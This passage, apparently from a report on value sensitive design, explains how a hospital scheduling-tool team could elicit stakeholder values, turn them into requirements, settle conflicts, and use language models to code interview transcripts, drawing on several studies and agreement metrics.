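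A checklist of values shows that a value matters to someone but not what they mean by it. A booking clerk and a doctor could both tick "fairness" even if the clerk means that patients should go in order of waiting time and the doctor means that the sickest should go first. The team would record agreement and discover the conflict only when it programmed the tool. No list is complete, so a patient whose main concern is her duty to her brother may also tick "autonomy" because it is the closest option.

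Open questions let people describe such a duty in their own terms. But people can only bring up what they know about or remember. A patient who doesn't know that the tool stores her refusals won't object to it, so a team that relied only on open questions could conclude that patients don't care about privacy. The researchers' terms are also still used later, to classify a story about a brother as being about care, family or responsibility. If the facilitator makes that decision without checking it, the list of values is partly the facilitator's own.

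It therefore makes sense to begin with open questions and show the list near the end, when it can remind people of what they have missed without shaping their first answers. Ziegfeld and colleagues suggest something similar for future workshops, with participants using the list themselves in a structured review. For each value a participant picks, the interviewer can ask for an example of the tool respecting it and one of the tool violating it. These examples would expose the disagreement between the clerk and the doctor within a minute or two.

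### Rewording what people say

People struggle to put their needs into words, and a language model might help. Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* with 26 software engineering students and professionals in Germany. Each wrote five requirements for a new code editor in the standard form "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]." A moderator gave these to GPT-4o, along with the person's age, gender, education and experience, and asked for clearer and more complete versions. The participants then compared the 130 rewrites with the originals.

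Participants typically rated the rewrites "better" for matching their intention, readability, clarity of reasoning and avoiding ambiguity. No participant's median rating on any of these was below "equal". In 43 percent of cases, participants said the rewrite brought out something important they hadn't stated, and in 35 percent, they said it helped them understand their own requirement. They found factual or logical errors in seven rewrites (5 percent).

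The ten more experienced participants found six of the seven errors in 50 rewrites, while the sixteen less experienced ones found the other in 80. Mircea and colleagues think the experienced group was better at noticing errors. If so, the true error rate is probably closer to 12 percent than to 5, and the people who most need help with wording are the least likely to notice the model's errors.

The improvement was also smaller for matching the person's intention than for readability, reasoning and ambiguity. Nine participants wrote that some meaning or focus was lost. A model can make a sentence read better without knowing anything about the person who wrote it, and readers may assume that a well-written sentence is accurate.

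The 43 percent is hard to interpret because a participant who agrees that an added detail matters would give the same answer whether she already wanted it or had just adopted a sensible suggestion. To tell these apart, researchers could mix in plausible details that the model had written for somebody else and count how often participants claimed those as their own. Participants also knew which version was the model's, so their opinion of AI may have affected their ratings. Mircea and colleagues state that they measured perceived improvement, and that patients or elderly users might respond differently from people who use programming tools.

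Suppose the woman in the hospital example writes, "As a patient, I want later appointments so that I can get my brother ready." A model might return, "As a patient with caring responsibilities, I want to choose my appointment times so that I can arrange alternative care in advance." The rewrite sounds more professional, and she might well prefer it. But she doesn't want alternative care, because she won't leave her brother with a stranger. A hospital that read only the rewrite might offer her a sitter. The team should keep her original sentence beside the rewrite and ask her about each added detail separately.

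### Exploring a value with generated images

People can mean very different things by a familiar word like "well-being". In *Augmenting Photo Elicitation Methods*, Figoli, Arzberger and colleagues (2025) used AI-generated images to explore what six PhD students meant by it. They adapted photo elicitation, an established technique in which an interviewer and a participant discuss photographs. An earlier comparison they cite found that photographs brought out more descriptive and situation-specific values than a standard values questionnaire did, but were less helpful for learning how people trade values off against each other.

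In each session of about 20 minutes, the participant defined well-being and picked three keywords. The researcher put these into a fixed prompt for the image generator Midjourney, which produced four pictures. The participant described the pictures and connected them to memories and feelings, then chose three new keywords. After three rounds, the participant looked at all twelve images and defined well-being again.

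At the start, five of the six participants described well-being mainly as physical and mental, but by the end their definitions had diverged. One participant first described feeling well and "at home" in her body and mind, and later described a system of people, other living beings and the natural environment rather than herself. The images were useful even when they were wrong, because participants could say what was missing. The interviewer could also point to details in them. When one participant spoke of well-being as moving from one state to another, the faded and broken colours in a picture helped explain the idea.

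It is unclear how much of the change came from the images, because Figoli and colleagues had no comparison group, and 20 minutes of talking about well-being with an attentive interviewer might have a similar effect. They conclude that the method helps people refine and express a view without fundamentally changing it. This seems inconsistent with the participant who moved from her own body and mind to an entire ecosystem. The prompt always asked for a poetic, expressionist scene and used settings that favoured variety and strangeness, which could easily push people towards nature, journeys and connection. The researchers acknowledge that the process may steer people away from what they really think.

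For the hospital, images might be a good way to start a conversation about what "being looked after" means to a patient, but they would be a poor way to measure how many patients hold a particular view.

### Models in place of people

Some teams may want to ask a model what participants would say instead of asking the participants themselves. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) tests part of this idea by comparing 23 language models with a representative sample of the US public and with AI practitioners. The models chose the most important values for responsible AI, rated their importance in particular contexts, resolved conflicts between them, and ranked software requirements that reflected them.

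In general, the models' answers were closer to the practitioners' than to the public's, and stressed fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o1-mini were exceptions and came closest to the public sample, while o1-preview and Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the practitioners. No model matched either group perfectly, and *Are We Aligned?* reports that agreement varied with the value and the situation. Newer models have replaced all four, so this ranking is probably out of date. The general pattern is more worrying for a design team, because developers who ask a model what the public wants may get back something close to their own priorities and mistake it for independent confirmation.

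The values the models favoured when asked directly also didn't always match the way they ranked requirements. A model could, for instance, rate privacy as very important and then put a privacy feature near the bottom of the list. Such a conflict is information about the model rather than about patients. Patients can give conflicting answers too, but an interviewer can ask a patient about hers and learn more about her.

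Even if a model's answers perfectly matched those of the US public, they wouldn't settle the hospital team's hardest questions. Those questions concern small groups, such as patients who have only a landline, whose views are hidden in an average over the whole population. A model playing a patient can help an interviewer rehearse and spot confusing questions, but the team shouldn't count its answers as patient responses.

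### Whether a chatbot changes the answers

A chatbot could instead interview the patients themselves, at any hour and in far larger numbers than a research team could. But talking to a model may change what people say they value. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 200 US adults.

The experiment had three phases. In each, participants read a real person's dilemma, wrote that person some advice, and filled in a 19-item version of a Schwartz values questionnaire. Every dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others, such as a better job in another city against a partner who wanted to stay. Nobody used AI in the first or last phase. In the middle phase, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 with each) before writing their advice. The other 50 read a fixed text, written by the same models,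 that went over the considerations already in the dilemma. Each chat lasted five messages or up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or promote any values.

To measure the effect, they sorted the Schwartz values into four broad groups. Openness to change and self-enhancement (which covers achievement and power) make up personal focus. Conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature) make up social focus. They subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, so that someone who rates everything highly doesn't appear to care more about everything, and then calculated:

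personal focus score = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

The weights reflect the number of questionnaire items in each group. A score above zero means the person places more importance on personal values than on social ones, and a score below zero means the opposite.

All four groups of participants started below zero, and the three that chatted with a model ended above it. Compared with the people who read the fixed text, their scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, on a questionnaire with a six-point scale. These shifts are between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, about as large as those in earlier studies that deliberately tried to change people's values. Most of the change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. People gave relatively more weight to success and status, but their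 raw ratings for concern about others hardly fell.

The differences between the chat groups and the comparison group had shrunk almost to zero by the end of the next task, which took about six minutes. Roughly a third of that change came from the comparison group's scores continuing to drift up, and the rest from the chat groups' scores falling.

The experiment can't show which part of the chat caused the shift. Chatting took people nearly four minutes longer than reading, and the extra time to think might have had some effect by itself. No group talked to a human, so a human interviewer might shift people's answers just as much. The models were also helping with someone else's dilemma rather than asking patients open questions about their own lives. Rahman and colleagues still recommend that anyone using a model to elicit values measure them before the conversation, by a separate method,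 or again after a delay.

Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far they shifted, so the hospital couldn't check for the problem by asking patients whether the chatbot seemed fair. Participants' advice also contained more of the words and ideas from their own chat than from another person's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. If a patient tells a chatbot that she wants "flexibility", the team should check whether the chatbot used the word first.

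More interviews wouldn't solve this. Random errors tend to cancel out as a sample grows, but all three models moved people in the same direction, so a survey of 5,000 patients could be as biased as a survey of 50. If the hospital asked patients after a chat whether they would give up a slot to someone sicker, they might be less willing than before the chat. The hospital could test for this with little effort by asking a random half of the patients that question before the chat and the rest after it.

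## Turning values into requirements and settling conflicts

Whichever way the hospital collects its answers, it will end up with statements such as "the tool should be fair", which a programmer can't turn into code. The lung-disease workshops used labelled scales and poker chips to turn values into rules. In 2013, the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a more general tool, the value hierarchy.

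### From a value to a requirement

A value hierarchy has three levels. The top level is the value. The middle level consists of norms for what people should do or avoid in a particular setting if they take the value seriously. The bottom level consists of design requirements that are specific enough to build and test.

Van de Poel's example, retold in the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, is a cage for hens. The value is animal welfare. Chickens in natural surroundings like to walk around, so the norm is sufficient living space, and the requirement is 1,100 square centimetres per bird. That is a little less than two sheets of A4 paper, and someone could accept both the value and the norm and still think the cage far too small. IoF2020, a European farming-technology project, gives a similar example for autonomy in *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* One norm is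 to refrain from steering users' decisions, and one requirement is to show users every option they have. According to IoF2020, one level can't be deduced from another, so people have to translate between them.

In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) describes two steps in turning a value into requirements. The team first settles what the value means, and then what it demands in this setting. He uses privacy to show how the chosen meaning changes the design. Some people understand privacy as secrecy, others as control over one's information, and others as information going only where it is appropriate, for instance to a doctor but not to an employer. A team designing a health app for secrecy would collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. A team designing for control would let users decide who sees what and change their minds later. A team designing for appropriate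 flows would build in rules about who may receive which information.

Fairness in the hospital tool divides in the same way:

| Level | Fairness as taking turns | Fairness as need |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | Fairness |
| Norm | No patient should overtake another who joined the list earlier | Patients whom a delay would harm most should go first |
| Requirement | Offer each free slot to the patient with the earliest referral date | Offer each free slot to the patient with the highest urgency grade, and use the referral date only to break ties |

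Suppose a free slot could go to a man with a stable condition who has waited 30 weeks or a woman with worsening symptoms who has waited six. The first requirement gives the slot to him and the second gives it to her. The word "fairness" doesn't settle who should get it, so whoever writes the requirement makes that choice, even if they think they are only filling in a technical detail.

The team then has to make smaller choices, such as whether a patient who refuses an offer keeps her place. This matters a great deal to the woman who can't leave her brother in the mornings. If the tool ranks by urgency, the team also has to decide how often a doctor should update the grades.

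A team can also work upwards from an existing requirement by asking what it is for. If the tool stops offering early slots to anyone who has refused two, the purpose may be efficiency, because each refusal delays offering the slot to someone else. Once the team has written down that purpose, it may notice a better way to achieve it, such as asking patients in advance which times they can't manage.

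### Kinds of conflict

Van de Poel separates conflicts between values from conflicts between people. His example of a conflict between values is a car that should be both sustainable and safe. A lighter car uses less energy but leaves less room for airbags and anti-lock brakes. People can disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means, or what it requires in a particular case. The booking clerk who wants patients to go in turn and the doctor who wants the sickest to go first both value fairness but disagree about what it means, so asking them to rate its importance wouldn't settle the conflict.

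He lists four ways of handling a conflict between values. In the hospital, filling slots quickly favours patients who can come at a few hours' notice, while fairness to carers favours longer notice. The team could:

- put both values on a common scale and look for the best total, which means deciding how many empty slots a day's extra notice is worth;
- set a minimum for each, such as filling 80 percent of slots and giving two days' notice for at least a third of them (invented figures);
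- specify one value differently, so that fairness means every patient gets some offers they could realistically accept, rather than an equal chance at every slot;
- invent a design that avoids the conflict, such as letting patients list suitable times beforehand.

When people disagree, they can negotiate, but Van de Poel warns that the powerful may get a compromise that suits them but is morally unacceptable. They can also deliberate, hoping to reach what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on what to do for different reasons. The clerk and the doctor might both accept a rule that ranks patients by urgency but moves anyone who has waited 40 weeks to the front. The clerk would accept it because it limits queue-jumping, and the doctor because the sickest still usually go first.

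### Value dams and flows

A team with dozens of stakeholders and a long list of possible features may want a quicker method than deliberation. One option is value dams and flows, in which the team asks stakeholders how they feel about each feature. Friedman and colleagues explain that the team first removes the dams, which are features that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly oppose. A strong objection from a minority can therefore rule out a feature that the majority likes. From the remaining features, the team favours the flows, which are those that many people find appealing.

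One team used the procedure to choose features and usage rules for a code and knowledge repository at a large software organisation. The designers of the parent-and-teenager phone app used the procedure to decide when not to collect certain data about teenagers.

Suppose the hospital surveys 60 people, including patients, carers and staff, and sets the dam at 10 percent (all figures are invented):

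| Feature | Like it | Strongly object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank patients by predicted attendance | 33 (55%) | 9 (15%) | Blocked |
| Let patients list times they can't manage | 41 (68%) | 1 (2%) | Favoured |
| Name the clinic in the text message | 20 (33%) | 5 (8%) | Allowed |
| Hold some slots until a clerk has phoned patients without mobiles | 14 (23%) | 7 (12%) | Blocked |

More than half the respondents like ranking by predicted attendance, probably because it would leave fewer slots empty. The nine who object may be thinking that the tool would push down patients who missed appointments because a bus didn't come or a relative fell ill. Six objectors are enough to reach the 10 percent threshold, so the nine block the feature. With a 20 percent threshold, blocking it would take twelve, so the hospital would build one of the most popular features in the survey.

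The result therefore depends on who sets the threshold. Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have used figures of around 7 to 10 percent, and they call the right figure an open research question. Even within that range, the choice can change the result, since the five people who object to naming the clinic are enough to block the feature at 7 percent but not at 10. If managers choose the threshold after seeing the survey results, they can choose the outcome. The hospital should set the threshold before the survey, together with patients who might be worse off because of the tool.

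A precise threshold can also make the survey look more precise than it is. If the 60 respondents were a random sample, 9 objectors would be consistent with about 8 to 26 percent of the whole population objecting, so the hospital couldn't be sure that the true share was above 10 percent.

The procedure's result also depends on who is in the sample. In *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (2026), Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues object that the procedure adds up responses without accounting for power or other ethically relevant differences between groups. Suppose that, in the last row of the table, all seven objectors are booking staff who don't want to make the calls, and only two of the 60 respondents rely on a landline. A rule meant to protect minorities would then let one small group block the only feature that would help another. Counting objections within each group would help,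 but the team would still have to decide whether extra work for a clerk matters as much as a patient's only chance of an earlier slot.

Dams also work better for optional features than for decisions the tool can't avoid. The hospital can leave the clinic's name out of a message, but it has to rank patients somehow. If a tenth of respondents strongly object to ranking by waiting time and another tenth to ranking by urgency, the procedure removes both and leaves the hospital without a rule.

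### A full case on Wikipedia

Van de Poel observes that few projects have carried several values from the start of a design to its end and then evaluated the result systematically. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) did much of this in an early project, described in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*. They built a tool for WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve Wikipedia's coverage of a topic such as medicine or military history. The number of WikiProjects peaked at about 2,157, but only 506 were active in July 2017. The tool recommended newcomers whom organisers could invite to join.

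The researchers worked in five steps. They studied the stakeholders, built prototype algorithms, worked out how to run the project in a way the community would accept, released and refined the tool, and evaluated it. The evaluation covered the tool's accuracy, its acceptability to stakeholders, and its effects on the community.

Their stakeholders were newcomers, organisers and Wikipedia as a whole. They posted questions for the organisers on the projects' discussion pages, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. For the other two, they relied on earlier research. They found two conflicts. Organisers tended to prefer experienced recruits, but Wikipedia also badly needed to keep beginners. Some organisers also thought that only an interest in the topic made someone a good fit, although earlier research had found that newcomers with personal ties to members did well too.

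Each finding led to a design choice. Organisers wanted to keep control of invitations, and one wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm", so the researchers ruled out full automation. They ranked inexperienced editors (5 to 99 edits) separately from experienced ones (100 to 999 edits) to keep the experienced editors from crowding out beginners. They kept both ideas of a good fit and ran four algorithms in parallel. Two matched newcomers to a project by the topics they edited, a third counted messages to current members, and the fourth looked for newcomers who had edited the same articles as members.

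The first batch of recommendations revealed a requirement that nobody had stated. Some of the recommended editors had been vandalising pages, so the researchers added a filter to exclude people with blocks, bans or warnings. They also withdrew two algorithms because some organisers found the reasoning behind them confusing. They later restored one, but not the one that counted messages to members. The researchers therefore dropped a possibly valid idea of a good fit because it was hard to explain.

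Over six months, 16 organisers received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. They invited experienced and inexperienced newcomers at almost the same rate, 34 and 32 percent. Experienced newcomers who were invited made 19 percent fewer edits within the project in the following week than in the week before, while similar editors who were not invited made 62 percent fewer. Invitations made no detectable difference for inexperienced newcomers.

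Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers, who chose whom to invite, may have picked the people most likely to stay. The researchers also sent a standard invitation to randomly chosen editors, which had no detectable effect. That fits the organisers' belief that a personal approach matters, but the standard invitations came from a researcher who didn't answer replies.

The separate rankings gave beginners an equal chance of an invitation, as the researchers intended. But the value behind them was helping beginners to stay, which the invitations apparently didn't do. The hospital could make the same mistake by sending everyone an equal number of offers, including people who can never come at a day's notice. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a study of algorithms that assign students to schools, mentions the same limit in the Wikipedia result and treats value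 conflicts as a continuing challenge for VSD.

Sometimes the remedy lies outside the algorithm. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) applies the same approach to a Wikipedia system that predicts the quality of edits. *Modeling Assumptions Clash* credits this later work with stressing that values also belong in the interface and in people's working practices. For the hospital, having a clerk call a list of landline numbers might improve fairness more than a better ranking formula would.

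### Systems that keep learning

The Wikipedia algorithms followed rules that the researchers had written. With machine learning, a team can write the right requirement and still get a system that violates it. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out returns for extra checks. To avoid bias, the designers remove ethnicity from the data, and then postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The network may still learn a biased pattern from a combination of the remaining data, and people may be unable to detect this by inspecting the network.

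They propose three changes to VSD. The first is to fill the middle level of the value hierarchy with norms written for AI. They take seven from earlier work on AI for social good, including testing a system in small steps before wide release, preventing people from gaming it, and tailoring explanations to the person receiving them. Like a ready list of values, these norms can help designers catch problems that stakeholders don't know to mention.

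The second change is to separate values a system should promote from values it must respect. Promoted values, which Umbrello and van de Poel take from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, usually become criteria to meet as far as possible. Respected values, such as fairness and human autonomy, usually become limits that every acceptable design must stay within. The hospital would then choose the design that filled the most slots while keeping the gap in waiting times between patients with and without mobile phones below a fixed number of days. If it treated the gap as a criterion instead of a limit, a large enough gain in filled slots could justify a gap of any size.

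The third change is to continue the process for as long as the system is in use. A learning system can acquire features its designers never intended, and it may lose values they built into it. Suppose carers make up 10 percent of the waiting list and receive 10 percent of the offers in the tool's first month. They often refuse early slots, the tool learns from the refusals, and by the sixth month they receive 4 percent (all figures are invented). The tool no longer meets the fairness requirement, although nobody has changed any requirements. The hospital would notice only if it compared offers across groups every month, which requires knowing which patients are carers. Some patients may not want to disclose this, so checking for fairness can conflict with privacy.

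A model that stops learning at release avoids this drift, but it still needs monitoring because the people and circumstances around it change. Values can change too. Van de Poel gives the example of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera. People felt it invaded their privacy even when it wasn't recording, so designers had to consider privacy in shared spaces as well as data privacy.

Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate their process with a German app for donating health data during the Covid-19 pandemic. They applied the process only on paper, after the app's release, so their account offers a plausible plan but no evidence that it works. Herrmann and colleagues also want stakeholders to be able to redefine values and renegotiate trade-offs after release, and argue that VSD gives them no way to do so. If the hospital's engineers measure fairness only by the definition they chose at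 the start, they could report good results for years after patients had stopped agreeing with it.

### The IEEE 7000 standard

A team that wants a formal procedure can use IEEE 7000, a standard for addressing ethical concerns in system design. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published it in 2021, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it the following year. At this step, the standard requires the team to turn the values it has identified and ranked into "ethical value requirements", and then turn those into system requirements.

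Ethical requirements can be technical, such as "the tool must not use past attendance to rank patients", or organisational, such as "a clerk phones patients who have no mobile". They can come from stakeholders or from the team's own analysis of a value. Value-based engineering, a method built on the standard, adds a risk analysis. The team considers how the system could violate each ethical requirement and writes system requirements to prevent that. It uses a quick threat analysis for a low-risk system and a fuller impact assessment for a high-risk one.

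The main benefit is a record that people can follow in both directions. An auditor who finds a strange rule in the hospital's specification can trace it to the concern that prompted it, and a patient representative who raised a concern can check whether it led to a requirement. The record wouldn't prove that the hospital chose the right requirement, since the team could properly document either version of fairness in the table above.

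### From what people value to what a team should build

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that VSD lacks a normative basis, meaning a theory of what is right. For example, a survey showing that most patients value short waits wouldn't establish that the hospital ought to build a tool that shortens them, especially if other people would be worse off. That conclusion also requires the premise that the hospital should pursue what most patients value, which no survey can establish. The same problem arises if a team infers priorities from the hospital's past decisions, or if people confirm that they hold a value a model inferred.

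The objection matters most when values conflict. Bleher and Braun argue in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2023) that an underlying moral theory provides criteria for ranking competing principles. Without such a theory, a team can record that the clerk and the doctor disagree but has no principled way to decide between them.

Suppose that 12 of the hospital's 60 respondents (20 percent, an invented figure) strongly object to offering slots to recent immigrants on the same terms as everyone else. Because they sincerely consider this important, it counts as a value under the founders' broad 2006 definition. It would also count as a value dam, since twice as many people object as the threshold requires. A team that followed the procedure mechanically would therefore block equal treatment.

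Van de Poel replies that designers shouldn't accept stakeholders' values without questioning them. Some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, but that doesn't make discrimination morally valuable. Designers should deliberate with stakeholders, rather than decide alone, to find values that there is good reason to pursue. In the hospital, the facilitator could ask the twelve why they object. Some may worry that their own wait will get longer, which the team can address for every patient. There would still be no good reason for the demand to put immigrants last.

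But saying that it lacks a good reason is already a moral judgement, and deliberation doesn't guarantee that the group will judge correctly. If the twelve were confident speakers and no recent immigrant took part, the group might talk itself into a "compromise" that gave immigrants every third slot.

A firmer safeguard is to exempt some commitments from the vote. Friedman and colleagues ask teams to state at the outset which values the project explicitly supports, which they note can help protect less powerful stakeholders. Umbrello and van de Poel's limits work similarly. If the hospital makes equal treatment a limit before the survey, it stands despite the twelve objections. Bleher and Braun hold that VSD needs links to political, legal and social governance, and in this case anti-discrimination law may settle the matter whatever the respondents think. But laws have also permitted discrimination,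 so a team can't leave all its moral judgement to them.

These safeguards succeed because they bring in a moral commitment from outside the survey, which largely supports Manders-Huits's point. Defenders of VSD can still deny that this commitment has to be a complete ethical theory. Van de Poel mentions critics who object, conversely, that the method assumes too many universal values, and he suggests that an approach meant for people who disagree about morality shouldn't depend on one theory. Under IEEE 7000, teams similarly consider a system's benefits and harms, its effects on people's character and the duties it involves. Someone who reasons from any of these can reject putting immigrants last.

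The theories agree less on whether to treat the man who has waited 30 weeks or the woman whose symptoms are getting worse first. Someone concerned with total harm would probably choose her, while someone who thinks the hospital made each patient a promise when they joined the queue might choose him. Neither position is discriminatory, and the survey and safeguards can't rule out either one. Somebody at the hospital has to decide, and the value hierarchy should record that person's name and reasons beside the requirement so patients know whom to challenge.

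## Using language models to find values in interviews and conversations

The hospital can trace a requirement back to a patient's concern only if somebody noticed the concern in what the patient said. If the team interviews 40 patients for an hour each (invented figures), someone has to read 40 transcripts, pick out the passages that express a value, and decide which value each one expresses. Researchers call this coding. Several groups have tested whether language models can do it, using interviews, casual chats and posts that people wrote for other reasons.

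### From a transcript to a list of values

The team first decides whether to give the model a fixed list of values or let it name the values it finds. In *LLM Use for Mental Health*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini a fixed list of twelve values from the VSD literature and had it label social media posts about chatbots and mental health. Van der Veek (2026) combined the two approaches in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization*. Van der Veek defined safety, privacy, autonomy and societal well-being in the prompt and asked the model for any other values that came up. The definitions are worth including because an earlier thesis that van der Veek cites found that models identified values more accurately when the prompt described each one.

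Next, the team decides whether to give the model each transcript whole or in pieces. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) tried both with two-hour interviews. When they split the transcripts, they used pieces of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and merged the results with another prompt. Neither approach was better with every prompt. Splitting is a risk for the hospital because a patient may mention her brother in the first ten minutes and explain in the last ten that she can't manage mornings. A model that processes the two passages separately can't connect them.

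The prompt should ask for a quotation to support each value. Li and colleagues required one for every label. Van der Veek's prompt goes further and makes the model work in stages. It lists possible values with exact quotes, describes what each value means to this speaker, rates its importance from 1 to 5, and then ranks the values against one another. For the woman who refuses early appointments, the output might look like this (the quotes and labels are invented):

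| Quote from the interview | Model's label | What the quote supports |
|---|---|---|
| "I get my brother ready every morning." | Benevolence | The label fits |
| "I'm not leaving him with a stranger." | Security | She may fear for his safety, or she may feel that looking after him is her job |
| "I'd rather the text didn't name the clinic." | Privacy | The label fits, but the quote doesn't show how much she minds |

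A simple text search can confirm that the speaker said the quoted words, which catches any quotes the model made up. A person still has to judge whether the words support the label.

Because a model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt, the team should run several prompts or several models and combine the results. At least two people should also code a sample of the transcripts independently, without seeing the model's labels. They then discuss their differences until they agree on one version and compare the model's labels with it.

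### Measuring agreement

Suppose experts choose security, benevolence and achievement as a patient's three main values, and a model chooses security, achievement and tradition. Jaccard similarity divides the number of values the lists share (two) by the number of different values across both lists (four), which gives 0.5.

Another common measure, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's choices that the experts also made, here 2/3. Recall is the share of the experts' choices that the model found, also 2/3. The formula is:

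F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives an F1 of 2/3, or about 0.67. The same pair of lists has a Jaccard score of 0.5, so one study's Jaccard score isn't directly comparable with another study's F1.

Neither measure accounts for order. If the model had listed tradition first, achievement second and security third, both scores would be the same, even though the experts left out its top choice. Rank-biased overlap accounts for order by comparing the top one, top two and top three values in turn, with the most weight on the top of the list. With equal weights, for simplicity, the model's original order would score 0.72 (the average of 1, 1/2 and 2/3), and the reversed order would score 0.22 (the average of 0, 0 and 2/3).

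Some agreement is luck. Anyone who picked three of the ten Schwartz values at random would get an F1 of 0.30 on average against an expert list of three. Cohen's kappa, for two coders, and Krippendorff's alpha, for any number of coders, correct for this. On both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

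Van der Veek and a second coder agreed on 96.9 percent of their decisions about whether a value was present in a conversation. Their kappa was 0.924, which implies that they would have agreed on about 59 percent by chance.

### Finding values and ranking them

Kostina and colleagues used language models to find values in 12 interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties, aspirations and family problems. Two of the four researchers work at an investment firm, and the project's practical aim was to understand what drives consumers. The models processed an English translation of the Chinese interviews. Nobody asked the interviewees to name their values, so the models had to infer them from stories and passing remarks.

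Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, coded every interview independently. They used 58 detailed values, which correspond to Schwartz's ten broad ones, and a majority vote decided the top three for each interview. Agreement among the experts was only 0.389 on Krippendorff's alpha, so the answer treated as correct was often one that some of the experts had not chosen.

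To find out how well a person does on such a task, the researchers compared each expert with the combined judgement of the others. They call the result the human ceiling. They then tested four open models, each with four prompts on whole and split transcripts. The table gives the average scores out of 100:

| | F1 | Jaccard | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (human ceiling) | 58.2 | 44.5 | 52.0 |
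| Qwen3 30B | 56.6 | 44.0 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1 | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 50.3 | 38.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 24.9 | 16.8 | 17.9 |

Qwen did nearly as well as a typical expert at choosing the three values, and 12 interviews are too few to tell which was better. But a typical expert matched fewer than two of the three values that the others chose. The typical expert's score isn't a strict limit for models, because a model could in principle match the majority more often than any single expert does. DeepSeek scored below 30, the score expected from random picking.

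Qwen scored 15 points lower than the experts on ranking. Van der Veek found the same weakness with easier material, 20 conversations in which a chatbot asked people to reflect on their values in a decision about public safety. The chatbot was looking for particular values, and participants often named theirs outright. Van der Veek tested Gemma 4 (the small e4b version), Phi-4-reasoning 14B and Qwen3.6 35B. All three agreed closely with the human coders on which values were present, with a kappa of at least 0.808. But the best kappa was only 0.570 on ranking and 0.513 on importance, compared with 0.820 and 0.860 between the two human coders.

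Those ranking scores leave out values that the model and the human coders both marked as absent. Including them raises the models' kappas to between 0.84 and 0.86, because it is easy to agree about a value that nobody mentioned. A team that gets a high score should check how much of it comes from agreement on absent values.

Models' weakness at ranking values matters to the hospital because most of its design decisions are about which value should take priority. A model might correctly report that a patient cares about both privacy and a short wait. But if the tool can fill slots faster by sending more detailed messages, the team needs to know which she cares about more, and it would do better to ask her than to rely on the model's ranking.

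Newer or larger models may score differently on both tasks, but Van der Veek's results suggest that general ability doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do. Phi-4-reasoning ranked values more like the human coders than Qwen3.6 did, even though it scored 67 percent on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions and Qwen3.6 scored 86 percent. Small models are also worth testing because they run on ordinary computers, so a hospital could code confidential interviews without sending them to an outside company.

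### Prompts, votes and shared errors

In the study by Kostina and colleagues, scores varied somewhat with the prompt and with whether interviews were split. The four models' average F1 was highest, at 49.0, when they received whole interviews and a short summary of the interviewee's background. It was lowest, at 41.3, when interviews were split and the prompt imitated the experts by starting from the 58 detailed values. Adding an instruction to stay objective because "there are no good or bad values" lowered the score on whole interviews and raised it slightly on split ones. A background summary may help a model interpret what someone says, but it could also lead the model to infer that person's values from their age or job.

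The researchers then combined the models in groups of three. A majority vote counts a value if most of the models choose it, while a Borda count gives a value more points the higher each model ranks it. Both methods scored 9.5 points higher on F1 than the single models' average, but that average includes DeepSeek. Adding the gain to the four models' average of 46.0 gives about 55.5, slightly below the score for Qwen alone. On ranking, the same calculation gives the Borda count about 41, compared with 37 for Qwen and 52 for the experts. Combining models is therefore mainly useful for a team that doesn't know in advance which model suits its interviews.

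Models may agree because they share an error, which voting can't correct. All four models assigned security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected something the experts overlooked, or that training may have biased them towards this value, but we can't tell which from the study. In van der Veek's thesis, the models' rankings also agreed more closely with one another (kappas of 0.62 to 0.70) than with the human coders' (0.54 to 0.57).

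A model that tends to label worry as security could easily mislead the hospital. Patients on a waiting list talk a lot about symptoms and worry, so the model might report security as the main value of nearly everyone. The team might then add reassuring messages to the tool, which wouldn't help the woman who needs someone she trusts to look after her brother.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. Llama's answers varied least from prompt to prompt, but Qwen matched the experts better. Llama's answers also varied much less across prompts than the experts' answers varied from person to person, and Kostina and colleagues interpret such low variation as overconfidence. They also checked whether each model's answers varied most on the values the experts disagreed about. The match was moderate at best, with a correlation of 0.457 for Qwen. Repeating a prompt will therefore reveal some,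 but not all, of the passages people would disagree about.

### Values from a month of chat

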